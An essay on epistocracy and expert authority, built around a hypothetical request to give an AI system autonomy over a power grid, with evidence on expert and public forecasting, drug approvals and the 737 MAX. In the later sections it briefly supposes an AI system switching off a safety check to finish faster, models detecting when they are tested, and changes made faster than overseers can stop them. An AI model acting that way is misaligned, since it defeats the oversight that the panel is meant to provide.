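Anyone who hires testers or picks engineers for a panel is already deciding who is qualified. Epistocrats would write such judgments into law and use them to determine how much power each person has. Brennan says in *Is Democracy Going Out of Fashion?* that most epistocrats still want the many to rule, just not quite everybody, and complains that critics confuse epistocracy with technocracy.

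### Mill's extra votes

Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government*, begins with two people who share an interest in some business and disagree about it. One of them has to give way, and Mill thinks it should be the one with worse judgment. He admits that nobody can tell which of two individuals is wiser, but thinks we can tell roughly for large groups. He concludes that nearly everyone should have a vote and the better educated should have more than one.

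Mill rejected wealth as a qualification for extra votes, except as a stopgap. Until the country had a trustworthy general examination, he would have gone by occupation, giving two or more votes to foremen, bankers and others who had done their jobs successfully for perhaps three years. University graduates could also have extra votes, as could anyone, however poor, who passed a voluntary exam. He thought it was an insult to deny someone a vote, but not to give them fewer votes than a better-informed person.

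Mill also held that the educated must never have enough votes to outvote everyone else combined, because they could then pass laws in their own favor. Suppose 10 million people vote on the grid request and 200,000 of them have relevant technical training. Under Mill's limit, each of the 200,000 could have up to 49 votes, since 200,000 × 49 = 9.8 million, the number of votes everyone else has. If 2 million graduates got extra votes instead, the limit would be four each.

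*The Place of Plural Voting in Mill's Conception of Representative Government* (2015) argues that Mill meant plural voting to last indefinitely, though many scholars have read it as a temporary step toward equal voting. Mill calls equal voting "in principle wrong", which supports the paper's reading.

### Brennan's right to a competent decision

Mill asked whose opinion deserves more weight. Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, asks what a government may force people to put up with. He imagines a jury that ignores the evidence and convicts the defendant anyway. Other juries convict because of a bizarre conspiracy theory or because the defendant is a Muslim. Nobody thinks the state should enforce these verdicts, and Brennan argues that voters are in the same position as jurors:

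1. It is unjust to force a high-stakes decision on people if those who made it were incompetent, or made it incompetently.
2. Electorates force such decisions on people.
3. Where every adult can vote, electorates often decide incompetently.
4. Restricting the vote to competent people would reduce this injustice without creating a worse one.

The first premise is about how people reach a decision, not whether the decision is right. If a doctor chooses a drug by reading the letters in a witch doctor's alphabet soup, he wrongs the patient even if the drug works. In a later wording that Munn quotes, Brennan says only that such decisions are "presumed to be unjust", which leaves room for exceptions.

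The second premise fits the grid request well, because households cannot opt out of the national grid. The third is more controversial. Reiss (2019), in *Expertise, Agreement, and the Nature of Social Scientific Facts*, replies that voters can choose sensibly with little information, for example by comparing candidates on the one or two issues they care about most. He cites a study of five US presidential elections in which about 75% of voters chose the candidate they would have chosen with full information. But the shortcuts voters develop from following two parties for years may not help them judge an unfamiliar request about grid software.

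Brennan admits that the fourth premise is partly a guess. A ruling party could write the exam to exclude its opponents, or an interest group could take control of the agency that runs it, so he suggests trying the idea in one US state first. *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* agrees that voters need more competence when more is at stake, but defends unrestricted suffrage because restricting the vote cannot guarantee a competent decision.

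Brennan's principle applies to experts too. If 11 eminent engineers approved the grid request after skimming a summary, they would violate the principle just as careless voters would. Their good record would not excuse them. Brennan says a defendant convicted by a careless jury can fairly reply that its care in other trials doesn't help him.

### Five forms of epistocracy

| Form | Who would decide the grid request |
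|---|---|
| Test for voters | Adults who pass an exam on the grid and the AI system |
| Extra votes | All adults, with several votes for those who have relevant training |
| Lottery with training | A few hundred adults, drawn by lot, who study the request before voting |
| Expert veto | The legislature, but a council of people who passed an exam can block its approval |
| Voting corrected for knowledge | All adults, but statisticians adjust the result to estimate what a well-informed public would have chosen |

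The lottery resembles a citizens' assembly, except that people who aren't drawn lose their vote. Lopez Guerra (2021) defends it against democrats, who think only universal suffrage is justified, and against epistocrats, who doubt it would produce a competent electorate. Its main attraction is that nobody has to pass an exam to enter the draw. But whoever designs the training for those drawn gains much of the influence an examiner would have.

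Brennan proposed a version of the veto, which *Finding the Epistocrats* (Kogelmann, 2022) describes as a council that could strike down laws but not make them. Such a council would prevent some wrong approvals and cause some wrong refusals. Suppose the legislature is right 80% of the time and the council, judging independently, is right 90% of the time, whether or not the AI system is safe. If the system is unsafe, the chance that both approve it is 2% (0.2 × 0.1), compared with 20% for the legislature alone. If it is safe, the chance of a wrong refusal rises from 20% to 28%, because both approve it only 72% of the time.

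What Brennan calls enlightened preference voting uses a quiz and some statistics to correct votes for knowledge. Suppose 60% of voters live in cities and 40% in the countryside, and 45% of city voters and 35% of rural voters support a proposal to grant an AI autonomy. The proposal gets 41% of the vote and loses. Among those who do well on the quiz, however, 70% of city voters and 40% of rural voters favor it. If those percentages are applied to everyone in each group, support rises to 58% and the proposal passes.

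The correction depends on the assumption that informed people resemble others in their group in everything except knowledge. If the rural voters who did well mostly work for power companies, statisticians would mistake their views for those of informed farmers. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, discuss AI tools that model what a group thinks, and they warn against treating the output as a binding decision. They see such models as compasses that can help people work out what they want.

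### When an expert agency is not an epistocracy

*What's Wrong with an Epistocratic Council?* (Vandamme 2019) treats unelected bodies that answer to elected ones as border cases, which some people consider democratic and others epistocratic. *Limited Epistocracy and Political Inclusion* (Jeffrey) distinguishes the two by where the authority comes from. If public health experts advise Congress and Congress passes a law, that is democratic. In what Jeffrey calls a limited epistocracy, experts in a technical field have authority because of their knowledge, and they can issue binding orders without an elected official's approval.

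Jeffrey's example is a merger of the US National Weather Service with FEMA, the federal disaster agency. FEMA's emergency powers would begin as soon as forecasters identified an emergency, instead of when a president or governor declares one, as happens now. After Hurricane Katrina, critics blamed Louisiana's governor and the mayor of New Orleans for declaring an emergency too slowly, and complained that President Bush had appointed an inexperienced FEMA director.

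An expert panel on the grid request would be a limited epistocracy by Jeffrey's test if engineers' professional bodies chose its members and its approval were final. It would be an ordinary agency if elected officials could overrule it in time. If overruling the panel took six months, the AI system might install 5,000 changes before the legislature could stop it.

Jeffrey's defense is strongest where a field has standards that outsiders already accept, as medicine and climate science do. To keep citizens involved, she would let experts issue only directives that leave people several options. The grid panel could certify three arrangements that each keep serious faults within the legal limit, perhaps with different regions bearing the remaining risk. The legislature could then choose among them, and the engineers would not have to decide whether Ana or Ben is right about how much harm to the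 north should count.

### Knowing better and being the boss

Estlund accepts that some people know more of the correct answers to political questions than others, but denies that this gives them authority. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he points out that a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and most of us have never consented to our government. He calls inferring authority from knowledge the expert/boss fallacy, and in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006) he applies this objection to the idea of giving economists more votes.

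Brennan replies that he never takes that step. He claims only that incompetent people should not have power over others, which is a reason to disqualify some people but leaves open whether anyone should be the boss. This answers the charge of fallacy, but if an exam excluded 95% of adults, the other 5% would rule everyone, and their power would still need a justification.

Estlund also has an argument that does not depend on the fallacy. He holds that people may exercise political power only on grounds that no reasonable point of view would reject. In *Why Not Epistocracy?* he grants that a well-educated population will tend to rule more wisely. But he argues that giving educated people more votes would not necessarily lead to wiser rule, because they might share some other feature that makes their judgment worse.

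If the educated are mostly rich or white, we could give the extra votes to a subset of them that matches the population by class and race. But someone could still suspect that this subset contains more racists, which is hard to measure, or has some harmful feature nobody has thought of. Estlund thinks such a suspicion is reasonable enough to block the scheme, given how often privileged groups have misused power. In the grid case, people who pass a test on AI may be unusually fond of the technology, and correcting for age and region would not remove that.

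Brennan accepts the objection for the sake of argument and replies that voting ages fail the same standard, since some 17-year-olds would vote better than many adults and can reasonably complain. He considers a good exam about as unjust as a voting age, and universal suffrage about as unjust as enforcing the verdicts of incompetent juries. One weakness in his comparison with children is that almost every child gains the vote by waiting, while an adult with little schooling or free time might never pass the exam, although Brennan thinks nearly anyone could with enough effort.

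Estlund's objection is also narrower than it may seem. He says he might not want to reject the greater power that elected legislators, appointed officials and judges have, and *Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that he has not ruled out every form of epistocracy. His objection therefore counts heavily against a law that ranks citizens by their knowledge of AI, but much less against an elected government that appoints engineers to do one job and can dismiss them.

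### Could an accurate panel still be biased?

Vandamme thinks epistemic democrats pay too little attention to impartiality, meaning not favoring some people over others for morally arbitrary reasons. A panel might forecast blackouts perfectly and still put the risk on the wrong people. Its members might do this deliberately, since voters could not remove them, or they might do it because they don't know how others live. An engineer, for example, may not realize that a village clinic has only four hours of battery power. In *On Epistocracy's Epistemic Problem*, Gibbons (2022) reports a similar objection from María Pía Méndez, who argues that a well-informed but homogeneous group would not reliably know how less informed citizens want policies carried out.

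Vandamme concedes that experts may be better than most people at considering a policy's total effects. Brennan adds that when a single vote is unlikely to decide the outcome, people tend to vote for what they think is the common good, so a large council would have little reason to favor itself. Vandamme answers that good intentions do not remove blind spots, though he acknowledges that it is hard to assess whether democracies are less biased. He would accept a council that only gives advice, partly because lobbyists have less reason to corrupt it.

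Brennan compares his veto council to a constitutional court. Vandamme objects that judges must justify their rulings by citing a constitution, while council members could veto a law for any reason. A grid panel would be closer to a court if it could refuse approval only by showing that the system is likely to exceed the legal fault limit.

Knowledge can bring biases. In *Against Epistocracy* (2019), Paul Gunn points to a strong link between political knowledge and dogmatism, and says that Brennan fails to explain why experts would avoid errors as damaging as those of voters. Brennan replied in *Paul Gunn's Forthcoming Hatchet Job in Critical Review* (2019) that Gunn attributes positions to him that he does not hold. Recruitment could make the problem worse. According to a critique that Econlib summarizes, an epistocracy needs people who will prescribe policies, so it tends to filter out those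 who doubt that they know enough. A minister who wants a firm answer on the grid request may pass over the researcher who says, perhaps correctly, that nobody can yet estimate the fault rate.

### Can anyone neutral identify the experts?

Reiss denies that anyone has superior judgment about politics in the way a pilot does about flying. A pilot and her passengers agree on the goal, and pilots know which actions will achieve it. In politics, goals conflict and nobody is sure what a policy will do. Social scientists also belong to rival schools, and each school has its own view of who counts as an expert. Most mainstream economists favor free trade, for example, but some economists outside the mainstream think it has kept poor countries poor. Reiss thinks any choice between the schools depends on theoretical and political convictions.

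Gibbons (2021), in *Political Disagreement and Minimal Epistocracy*, replies that voters can be informed or uninformed about many facts that no expert disputes, such as what a candidate has proposed or how much the government spends on defense. A test could cover only those facts. For the grid request, it might include questions about which changes the system could make alone and who could switch it off.

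Such a test would be fair, and it would catch voters who had misunderstood the proposal. But someone could get full marks without knowing whether the system is safe. Gibbons leaves open whether people who know the basic facts make better decisions overall. Kogelmann notes that no exam can detect whether people will vote morally, since anyone can give the expected answers.

Some of the grid request is technical by Reiss's criteria. Engineers agree that a relay should cut off a damaged line and leave the healthy ones running, and they know how to test whether it does. The question of whether an AI system will behave well over years of unsupervised work is closer to the political questions Reiss describes, because researchers disagree about both the likely failures and how to find them. Whoever appoints the panel could accept the standards of power engineering as given, but would probably have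 to take sides in the disagreements among AI researchers.

### Who is an expert on highly autonomous AI?

| Candidates | What they probably know best | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model developers | How they trained the system and how it has failed so far | Conditions on the real grid |
| Outside evaluators | How to design tests that could prove the developer wrong | Whatever the developer does not show them |
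| Security specialists | How an attacker would use the system | Faults that need no attacker |
| Forecasters | How to turn scattered evidence into a probability | Rare events with few precedents |
| Grid engineers | How a fault spreads from one line to the next | Why the AI system proposes a bad change |
| Ethicists | Which values conflict and which arguments are inconsistent | How often the system will fail |

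Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, give a way to check how far to trust each group's judgment. Kahneman had studied errors of judgment, and Klein had studied the skill of firefighters and other professionals. They agreed that people develop reliable intuitions under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for cues to predict what will happen, and people must have enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Firefighters and nurses often meet both conditions, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters do not.

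Grid engineers get quick feedback on ordinary equipment, since a wrongly set relay trips when it shouldn't and somebody soon finds out why. Security specialists also get quick feedback when they attack a test system, although real attackers change their methods. Forecasters can score themselves on questions that resolve within months, but not on a blackout that might happen once in a century. Developers see thousands of small failures and may become good at predicting the next one. Ethicists rarely get feedback that shows whether they were right, so a panel should judge their arguments rather than defer to their conclusions.

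Probably nobody yet meets the conditions for judging the whole question of whether a highly autonomous system will stay safe. Suppose an engineer reviews 50 changes a week from a system that makes one serious fault per 10,000 changes. She will see a serious fault about once every four years, and by then the developer may have replaced the model several times. What she learned about the old model's faults may not apply to the new one.

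Kahneman and Klein also observed that professionals can be skilled at some of their tasks and not others, and that their confidence is a poor guide to which tasks they are skilled at. A researcher who can tell at a glance when an AI system's code will crash may feel just as sure, with much less reason, about how the system would respond to an attack on the grid. The two conditions concern intuition, however, and someone without reliable intuitions can still calculate the highest fault rate consistent with the trial results, or show that a test left out cold weather. A panel should therefore ask its members for reasoning that others can check instead of accepting their verdicts on trust.

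### Conflicts of interest and private knowledge

The people who know most about the strongest AI systems work for the companies that build them. Suppose the developer of the grid system plans to run it on a new model that nobody outside the company has tested, and many employees privately doubt that the model is safe to release.

An outside expert who had studied only the company's public models could be badly wrong about the new one. This is a good reason for an approving body to hear from employees, but not to let them decide, because most have a financial interest in their company's success and the company controls what they may disclose.

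A warning from insiders is usually stronger evidence than their reassurance, because it goes against their interest. Suppose a developer would call its system safe 95% of the time if it were safe and 70% of the time if it were not. If the approving body initially considers safe and unsafe equally likely, the developer's endorsement raises the probability of safety only to 58% (0.95 / 1.65). If the developer declines to call the system safe, the probability that it is unsafe rises to 86% (0.30 / 0.35). Employees who voice doubts on their own do not speak for the company, and some may have other motives, such as a long-standing wish to stop AI development, but their doubts still deserve more weight than the company's assurance.

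Other candidates have interests too, and these do not all favor approval. Outside evaluators may depend on the developer for access and for their next contract. Security specialists may sell the protection that an autonomous system would need. Grid engineers who approve changes could lose that work if the system no longer needs their approval, which gives them a reason to find it unsafe. A researcher who has publicly predicted disaster, or publicly dismissed it, has a reputation to protect. Excluding everyone with an interest might leave nobody who understands the system, so a panel usually has to disclose its members' interests and make sure they do not all favor the same decision.

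### Checks on a proposed panel

Someone who has to judge a panel, before or after its appointment, could work through these questions:

- **Which questions will it answer?** For each one, at least one member should have relevant skill. If a question is about how much risk to accept, the members' technical skill gives them no special standing to answer it.
- **How have the members learned whether they were right?** Ask each of them for similar cases with known outcomes, how many there were, and how long the results took to arrive. "Twenty years in AI" does not answer this.
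- **Who chose them, and by what criteria?** Show the criteria to a well-informed supporter of the request and a well-informed opponent before anyone knows the names. If one of them rejects the criteria outright, find out why.
- **What would each member gain or lose from approval, and from refusal?** Include shares, consulting work, likely future employers and earlier public predictions.
- **Have they seen what the developer has seen?** They need the failed tests as well as the successful ones, results for the version that will actually run, and a way to question employees without their managers present.
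- **Who would notice a harm that the members would not?** For the grid, this might be someone who runs a rural clinic or repairs lines in winter.
- **Can a member answer "nobody knows yet"?** A panel that can only approve or refuse will turn that answer into one or the other, so it should be able to publish its doubts and dissents.
- **Who can overrule the panel, and how quickly?** Compare that time with how much damage the system could do before the decision took effect.

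## Check the record of the experts

Few candidates for a panel on AI autonomy could list many similar decisions with known outcomes, but an organizer can still check how well experts as a group have done on questions whose answers are now known. The largest records come from forecasting studies, in which researchers collect people's predictions and later compare them with what happened. Drug and aircraft regulators have a record on a task closer to the grid request, because they must approve or refuse a product based on evidence supplied mostly by its maker.

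### Political experts since the 1980s

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began studying experts during the Cold War. Harford (2026) writes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that Tetlock found it odd that respected analysts disagreed so deeply about how the conflict was going. He collected tens of thousands of probability forecasts from 284 specialists and published the results in 2005.

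Experts in that study predicted better than chance, although people often cite it as proof that they don't. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) reject that reading in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields, and on changes of leader, policy and economic indicators they had trouble beating a simple extrapolation from past rates. The earlier study had no data on forecasts beyond five years.

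The later paper scores some longer-range forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. Over periods of up to 25 years, specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. The samples were small and the definition of an expert was crude, but the result suggests that expertise can help with one question and not with another that seems similar.

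Tetlock and colleagues also note that people tend to underestimate how fast a risk adds up over time, an error a grid panel could easily make. If the chance of a regional blackout is 1% each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in 25 years is about 22% (1 − 0.99²⁵). An organizer could ask each panelist for both the one-year and 25-year chances and question any pair that is inconsistent.

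### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, cites the study of political experts as a reason to doubt that its respondents could foresee AI progress. But it adds that although individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, progress in many technologies has followed regular trends, which experts could use to make forecasts.

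From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, held a tournament that tested experts' forecasts of AI. It brought together specialists in various risks to humanity and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes these as two groups with different claims to know about the future. The 169 participants answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another.

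Of the 172 questions, 38 had known answers when the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* On four questions about AI, the two groups had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
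| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts came closer on all four results, but both groups thought the Olympiad result very unlikely. If either group had voted on it, the majority would presumably have been wrong. All four results also came about because AI models improved faster than expected, so they aren't four separate tests of the experts.

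On climate technology, by contrast, both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts did so by more. The experts therefore expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their accuracy on AI may partly reflect enthusiasm as well as knowledge.

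Over all 38 questions, experts in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A separate sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put a typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

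Individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favors such rules. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still didn't beat the rule that extends the trend.

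A gain of one standard deviation from pooling estimates matters more to the organizer of a grid panel than a gap of 0.18 between kinds of forecaster. It would make sense to collect each member's estimate of the fault rate separately, take the median, and compare it with the trend in the system's past faults.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The same institute has run monthly surveys since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including leading computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also answer the questions. More accurate forecasts earn higher payments.

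The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports that in the first three LEAP surveys, the public predicted less AI progress than the experts in 71% of comparable forecasts and more in 21%. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of math problems that might take a doctoral student days, the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 and the median member of the public expected 50%. AI had reached 94% by September 2026, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), so both groups expected progress to be years slower than it was, though the experts were closer.

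Other forecasts were soon out of date. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that AI would score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. A model scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. A reader of that post pointed out that the model had solved five of only 15 problems, so the jump in ability may be smaller than it looks.

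In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by the time it takes a human expert. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 hours for superforecasters and 3 hours for the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that a model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

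The largest surprise was in mathematics. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems that a mathematics institute selected in 2000. The median expert on the panel gave AI a 60% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2040. In a separate survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median estimate of when AI would solve a problem of that kind was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

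Todd, a member of the panel, concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most and that experts did better. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, because what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. His comparison is informal and covers questions he chose, but it shows the danger of weighting people's forecasts by their record in another field. An organizer who gave superforecasters extra weight for their success in geopolitics would have made the panel's AI forecasts worse.

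Some forecasts were accurate, and others were too high. In a survey about 2025, the median forecasts were right or nearly right on four benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* They were 20 percentage points too low on a fifth, Cybench, which tests hacking. Cybench could be the most important of the five for a body worried about attacks on a power grid. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75%.

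The panel's four groups of experts, which included academics and employees of AI companies, hardly differed in their predictions. Of 408 comparisons between the groups, 32 were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 20. This is mildly reassuring about conflicts of interest, which might have led employees to predict faster progress. But employees might risk a great deal by calling their employer's product unsafe, whereas predicting fast progress carries no risk for them.

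We should also discount the public's poor result somewhat, because the median member of the public spent only 29 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 for experts and 90 for superforecasters. Members of a citizens' assembly would spend days on one question and could ask the experts for help, so they might forecast much better than people answering alone.

Surveys of experts are also easy to misread. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that the wording of a question, the choice of respondents and any figure they see first can affect the answers. The institute asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that very rapid progress had occurred. The average answer was 23%, and the institute initially reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of such progress by 2030. But an expert who was certain that exactly 23% of the panel would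 say so would also have answered 23%, so the answers can't be read as probabilities. The institute corrected its report after readers objected.

### Does short-term accuracy identify who is right about catastrophe?

An approving body would like to use short-term forecasts to decide whom to trust about rare disasters. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. If the people who forecast the next three years most accurately had mostly favored one of these figures, that would be a reason to prefer it.

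The correlations between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero, so the best forecasters were about as divided as the worst. This result could change, because only 38 questions had answers and many had nothing to do with AI. The next large group of answers is due in 2030.

Bringing the two sides together doesn't make it easier to choose whom to trust when their estimates start so far apart. In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The skeptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds.

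Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, explain that the usual forecasting tournaments work poorly here because feedback is slow and short-term events that can stand in for long-term ones are hard to find. The grid request is easier in one way, because small faults occur every month and an organizer can score forecasts of them. But a panelist who predicts small faults well may still be wrong about the chance of a regional blackout, especially if blackouts have different causes.

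Even large crowds may forecast less accurately on the questions that matter most. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

### Drug approvals

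Before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides on a new drug, it may consult an advisory committee of outside doctors, statisticians and other specialists. The members read the company's trial results and the agency's own analysis, question both sides in public, and vote. Since 2007 they have voted simultaneously, because the agency worried that early votes were swaying later ones. The FDA doesn't have to follow the result.

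The FDA usually follows its advisory committees' votes. Daval and colleagues (2023) studied votes from 2010 to 2021 and found that the agency's actions agreed with 88% of them. It approved 97% of the new drugs that committees supported and about a third of those they opposed. Zhang and colleagues (2019), who looked at a wider range of votes from 2008 to 2015, found disagreement in 22% of cases, and the FDA was stricter than the committee in three-quarters of these. The rates depend on which votes researchers include and when they stop counting, since a drug that the agency first rejects may be approved later with new data.

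We need later evidence to judge whether experts were right, because two groups who read the same trial can agree and both be wrong. Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Only three left the market for safety reasons, but about a third had some later safety problem, typically one that required a new warning. Half of those problems took more than four years to appear.

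Many such cases can happen even when the experts are competent, because testing can miss a rare fault, as in the grid trials. If a side effect harms one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has a 74% chance of containing no case.

The case of Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, shows the same weakness in judging benefit. The FDA approved it in 2011, relying mainly on one trial of 463 women. A later trial of about 1,700 found no benefit, and the agency withdrew its approval in 2023. Because the advisers shared the same evidence, adding more of them wouldn't have corrected the error, as the second trial did.

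Shared evidence can also make experts too cautious. In 2010 the FDA severely restricted the diabetes drug Avandia after an analysis combining many small trials linked it to heart attacks. Most of those trials were not designed to study the heart. The agency lifted most of the restrictions three years later, after independent researchers re-examined a large trial and found no increase in heart attacks.

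The approval of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab raises a question about incentives. In November 2020, ten of the FDA's 11 outside advisers voted against treating the drug's one favorable trial as primary evidence that it worked, and the other was uncertain. The FDA approved it seven months later because it removed protein deposits from the brain. Three advisers resigned, and congressional investigators later criticized how closely the agency had worked with the manufacturer, Biogen. If the approval was a mistake, it was not because the outside experts lacked competence. Biogen dropped the drug in 2024 without finishing the trial meant to confirm its benefit, so we may never know whether the approval was justified.

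Advisers have incentives as well. Pham-Kanter (2014) examined about 15 years of committee votes and found that members with financial ties only to the company seeking approval were more likely to vote for its drug. Members with ties to both that company and its competitors showed no such bias. If the same is true of AI panels, an engineer who has consulted for five developers may be a safer choice than one who has consulted only for the applicant.

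### The Boeing 737 MAX

In 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's new 737 MAX airliner. One crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In each case a single sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS kept pushing it down.

The FAA had delegated much of the safety assessment to Boeing employees authorized to act on its behalf. This arrangement is old and has a practical justification, since a manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft better than any outsider and the agency could never hire enough people to check everything. But it also meant that most of what the FAA knew about MCAS came from Boeing. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development, and some FAA officials responsible for reviewing the plane didn't realize this.

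According to a 2020 report by the House Transportation Committee, they also didn't know that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react to a false activation in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. The company also had a financial reason to play down the software, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required pilots to train in a simulator. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

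The assumption about pilots and the reliance on one sensor were failures of competence, but people inside Boeing had the information to correct both. The deeper failure was one of incentives, which led the company to leave out information that the regulator had no separate way to learn. This made the shared evidence incomplete, so a second panel of aviation experts reading the same documents would probably have approved the plane too.

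The FAA made another mistake after the first crash. Its own analysts rightly warned that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. But the agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and relied on reminding pilots of the emergency procedure to keep the risk acceptable.

### How much of this applies to AI autonomy

Most of the AI forecasts above are about capability, or what a system can do. Whether to approve the grid request depends more on trustworthiness, which is about what the system will do when an attacker feeds it false data or nobody is checking. A researcher might predict next year's coding scores perfectly and have no idea whether the system will switch off a safety check to finish a task faster. Better scores could even make harm harder to forecast, since a more capable system can cause failures that weaker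 ones could not.

Some of the risk also depends on what people do, including how hard a hostile state tries to attack the grid and whether the operator keeps enough engineers to step in. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the people with the best records of forecasting AI earned them on technical questions, and that their political and economic forecasts have been less accurate.

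An approval decision also needs two conditional forecasts, one for what will happen if the system gets autonomy and one for what will happen if it doesn't. Only the forecast for the chosen option can be checked against what happens. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialized AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that conditional questions are still a challenge. A panel could use such a forecaster as another opinion on the fault rate. But if the forecaster runs on the same model as the grid system, it may share that system's blind spots.

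Bad approvals get more attention than good ones. Congress issued a report on the 737 MAX, but it doesn't issue reports on airliners that flew safely for 30 years, even though the FAA delegated much of the work of certifying those too. Judging experts by famous disasters would therefore make them look far worse than they are. Wrong refusals have the opposite effect because they often go undetected.

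Drug regulators also work with evidence that has no close equivalent for AI. They can compare thousands of patients who took a drug with similar patients who didn't, and the drug that pharmacies sell is the same one that was tested. An AI developer may replace a model several times a year, and some models can detect when they are being tested. Even with their better evidence, regulators missed safety problems in about a third of new drugs, so an AI panel has no reason to expect to miss fewer.

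This record favors experts over an uninformed public on the factual parts of the grid request, at least for questions that will be resolved within a few years. It gives much less reason to prefer AI specialists to skilled generalists, and no reason to trust either group's estimate for a once-in-a-century disaster. The experts' advantage also depends on who controls the evidence. If the developer runs every trial and decides what to report, the panel is in the same position as the FAA in 2017, and an organizer would gain more by sending one engineer to run independent tests than by adding ten eminent experts to the panel.

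## Check the record of the public: polls, referendums and citizens' assemblies

The public's record is harder to score than the experts', because poll and referendum questions rarely have answers that later become known. Questions in forecasting studies do, and members of the public answered them less accurately than experts, but they answered quickly and alone. A poll respondent risks nothing, a voter helps make a real decision, and a member of a citizens' assembly hears days of evidence first. People who judge badly in one of these settings might judge well in another.

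### What Americans say about AI acting alone

In September 2026, AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 American adults from a randomly recruited panel, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Labow reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Ortutay and Sanders. Democrats and Republicans agreed on this, but many distrusted the people who would exercise that control. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, the most common answer was neither, at 39%.

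That result reveals little about how much autonomy people would allow AI, because few would oppose human control in the abstract. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a more useful survey of 3,488 adults. It covered eight healthcare tasks and separated support for AI working alone, AI with a final human review, and no AI. For translating for a patient, 26% would let AI work alone, 52% wanted a human review and 12% wanted no AI. For deciding insurance claims, only 5% would let AI work alone, and 46% wanted no AI.

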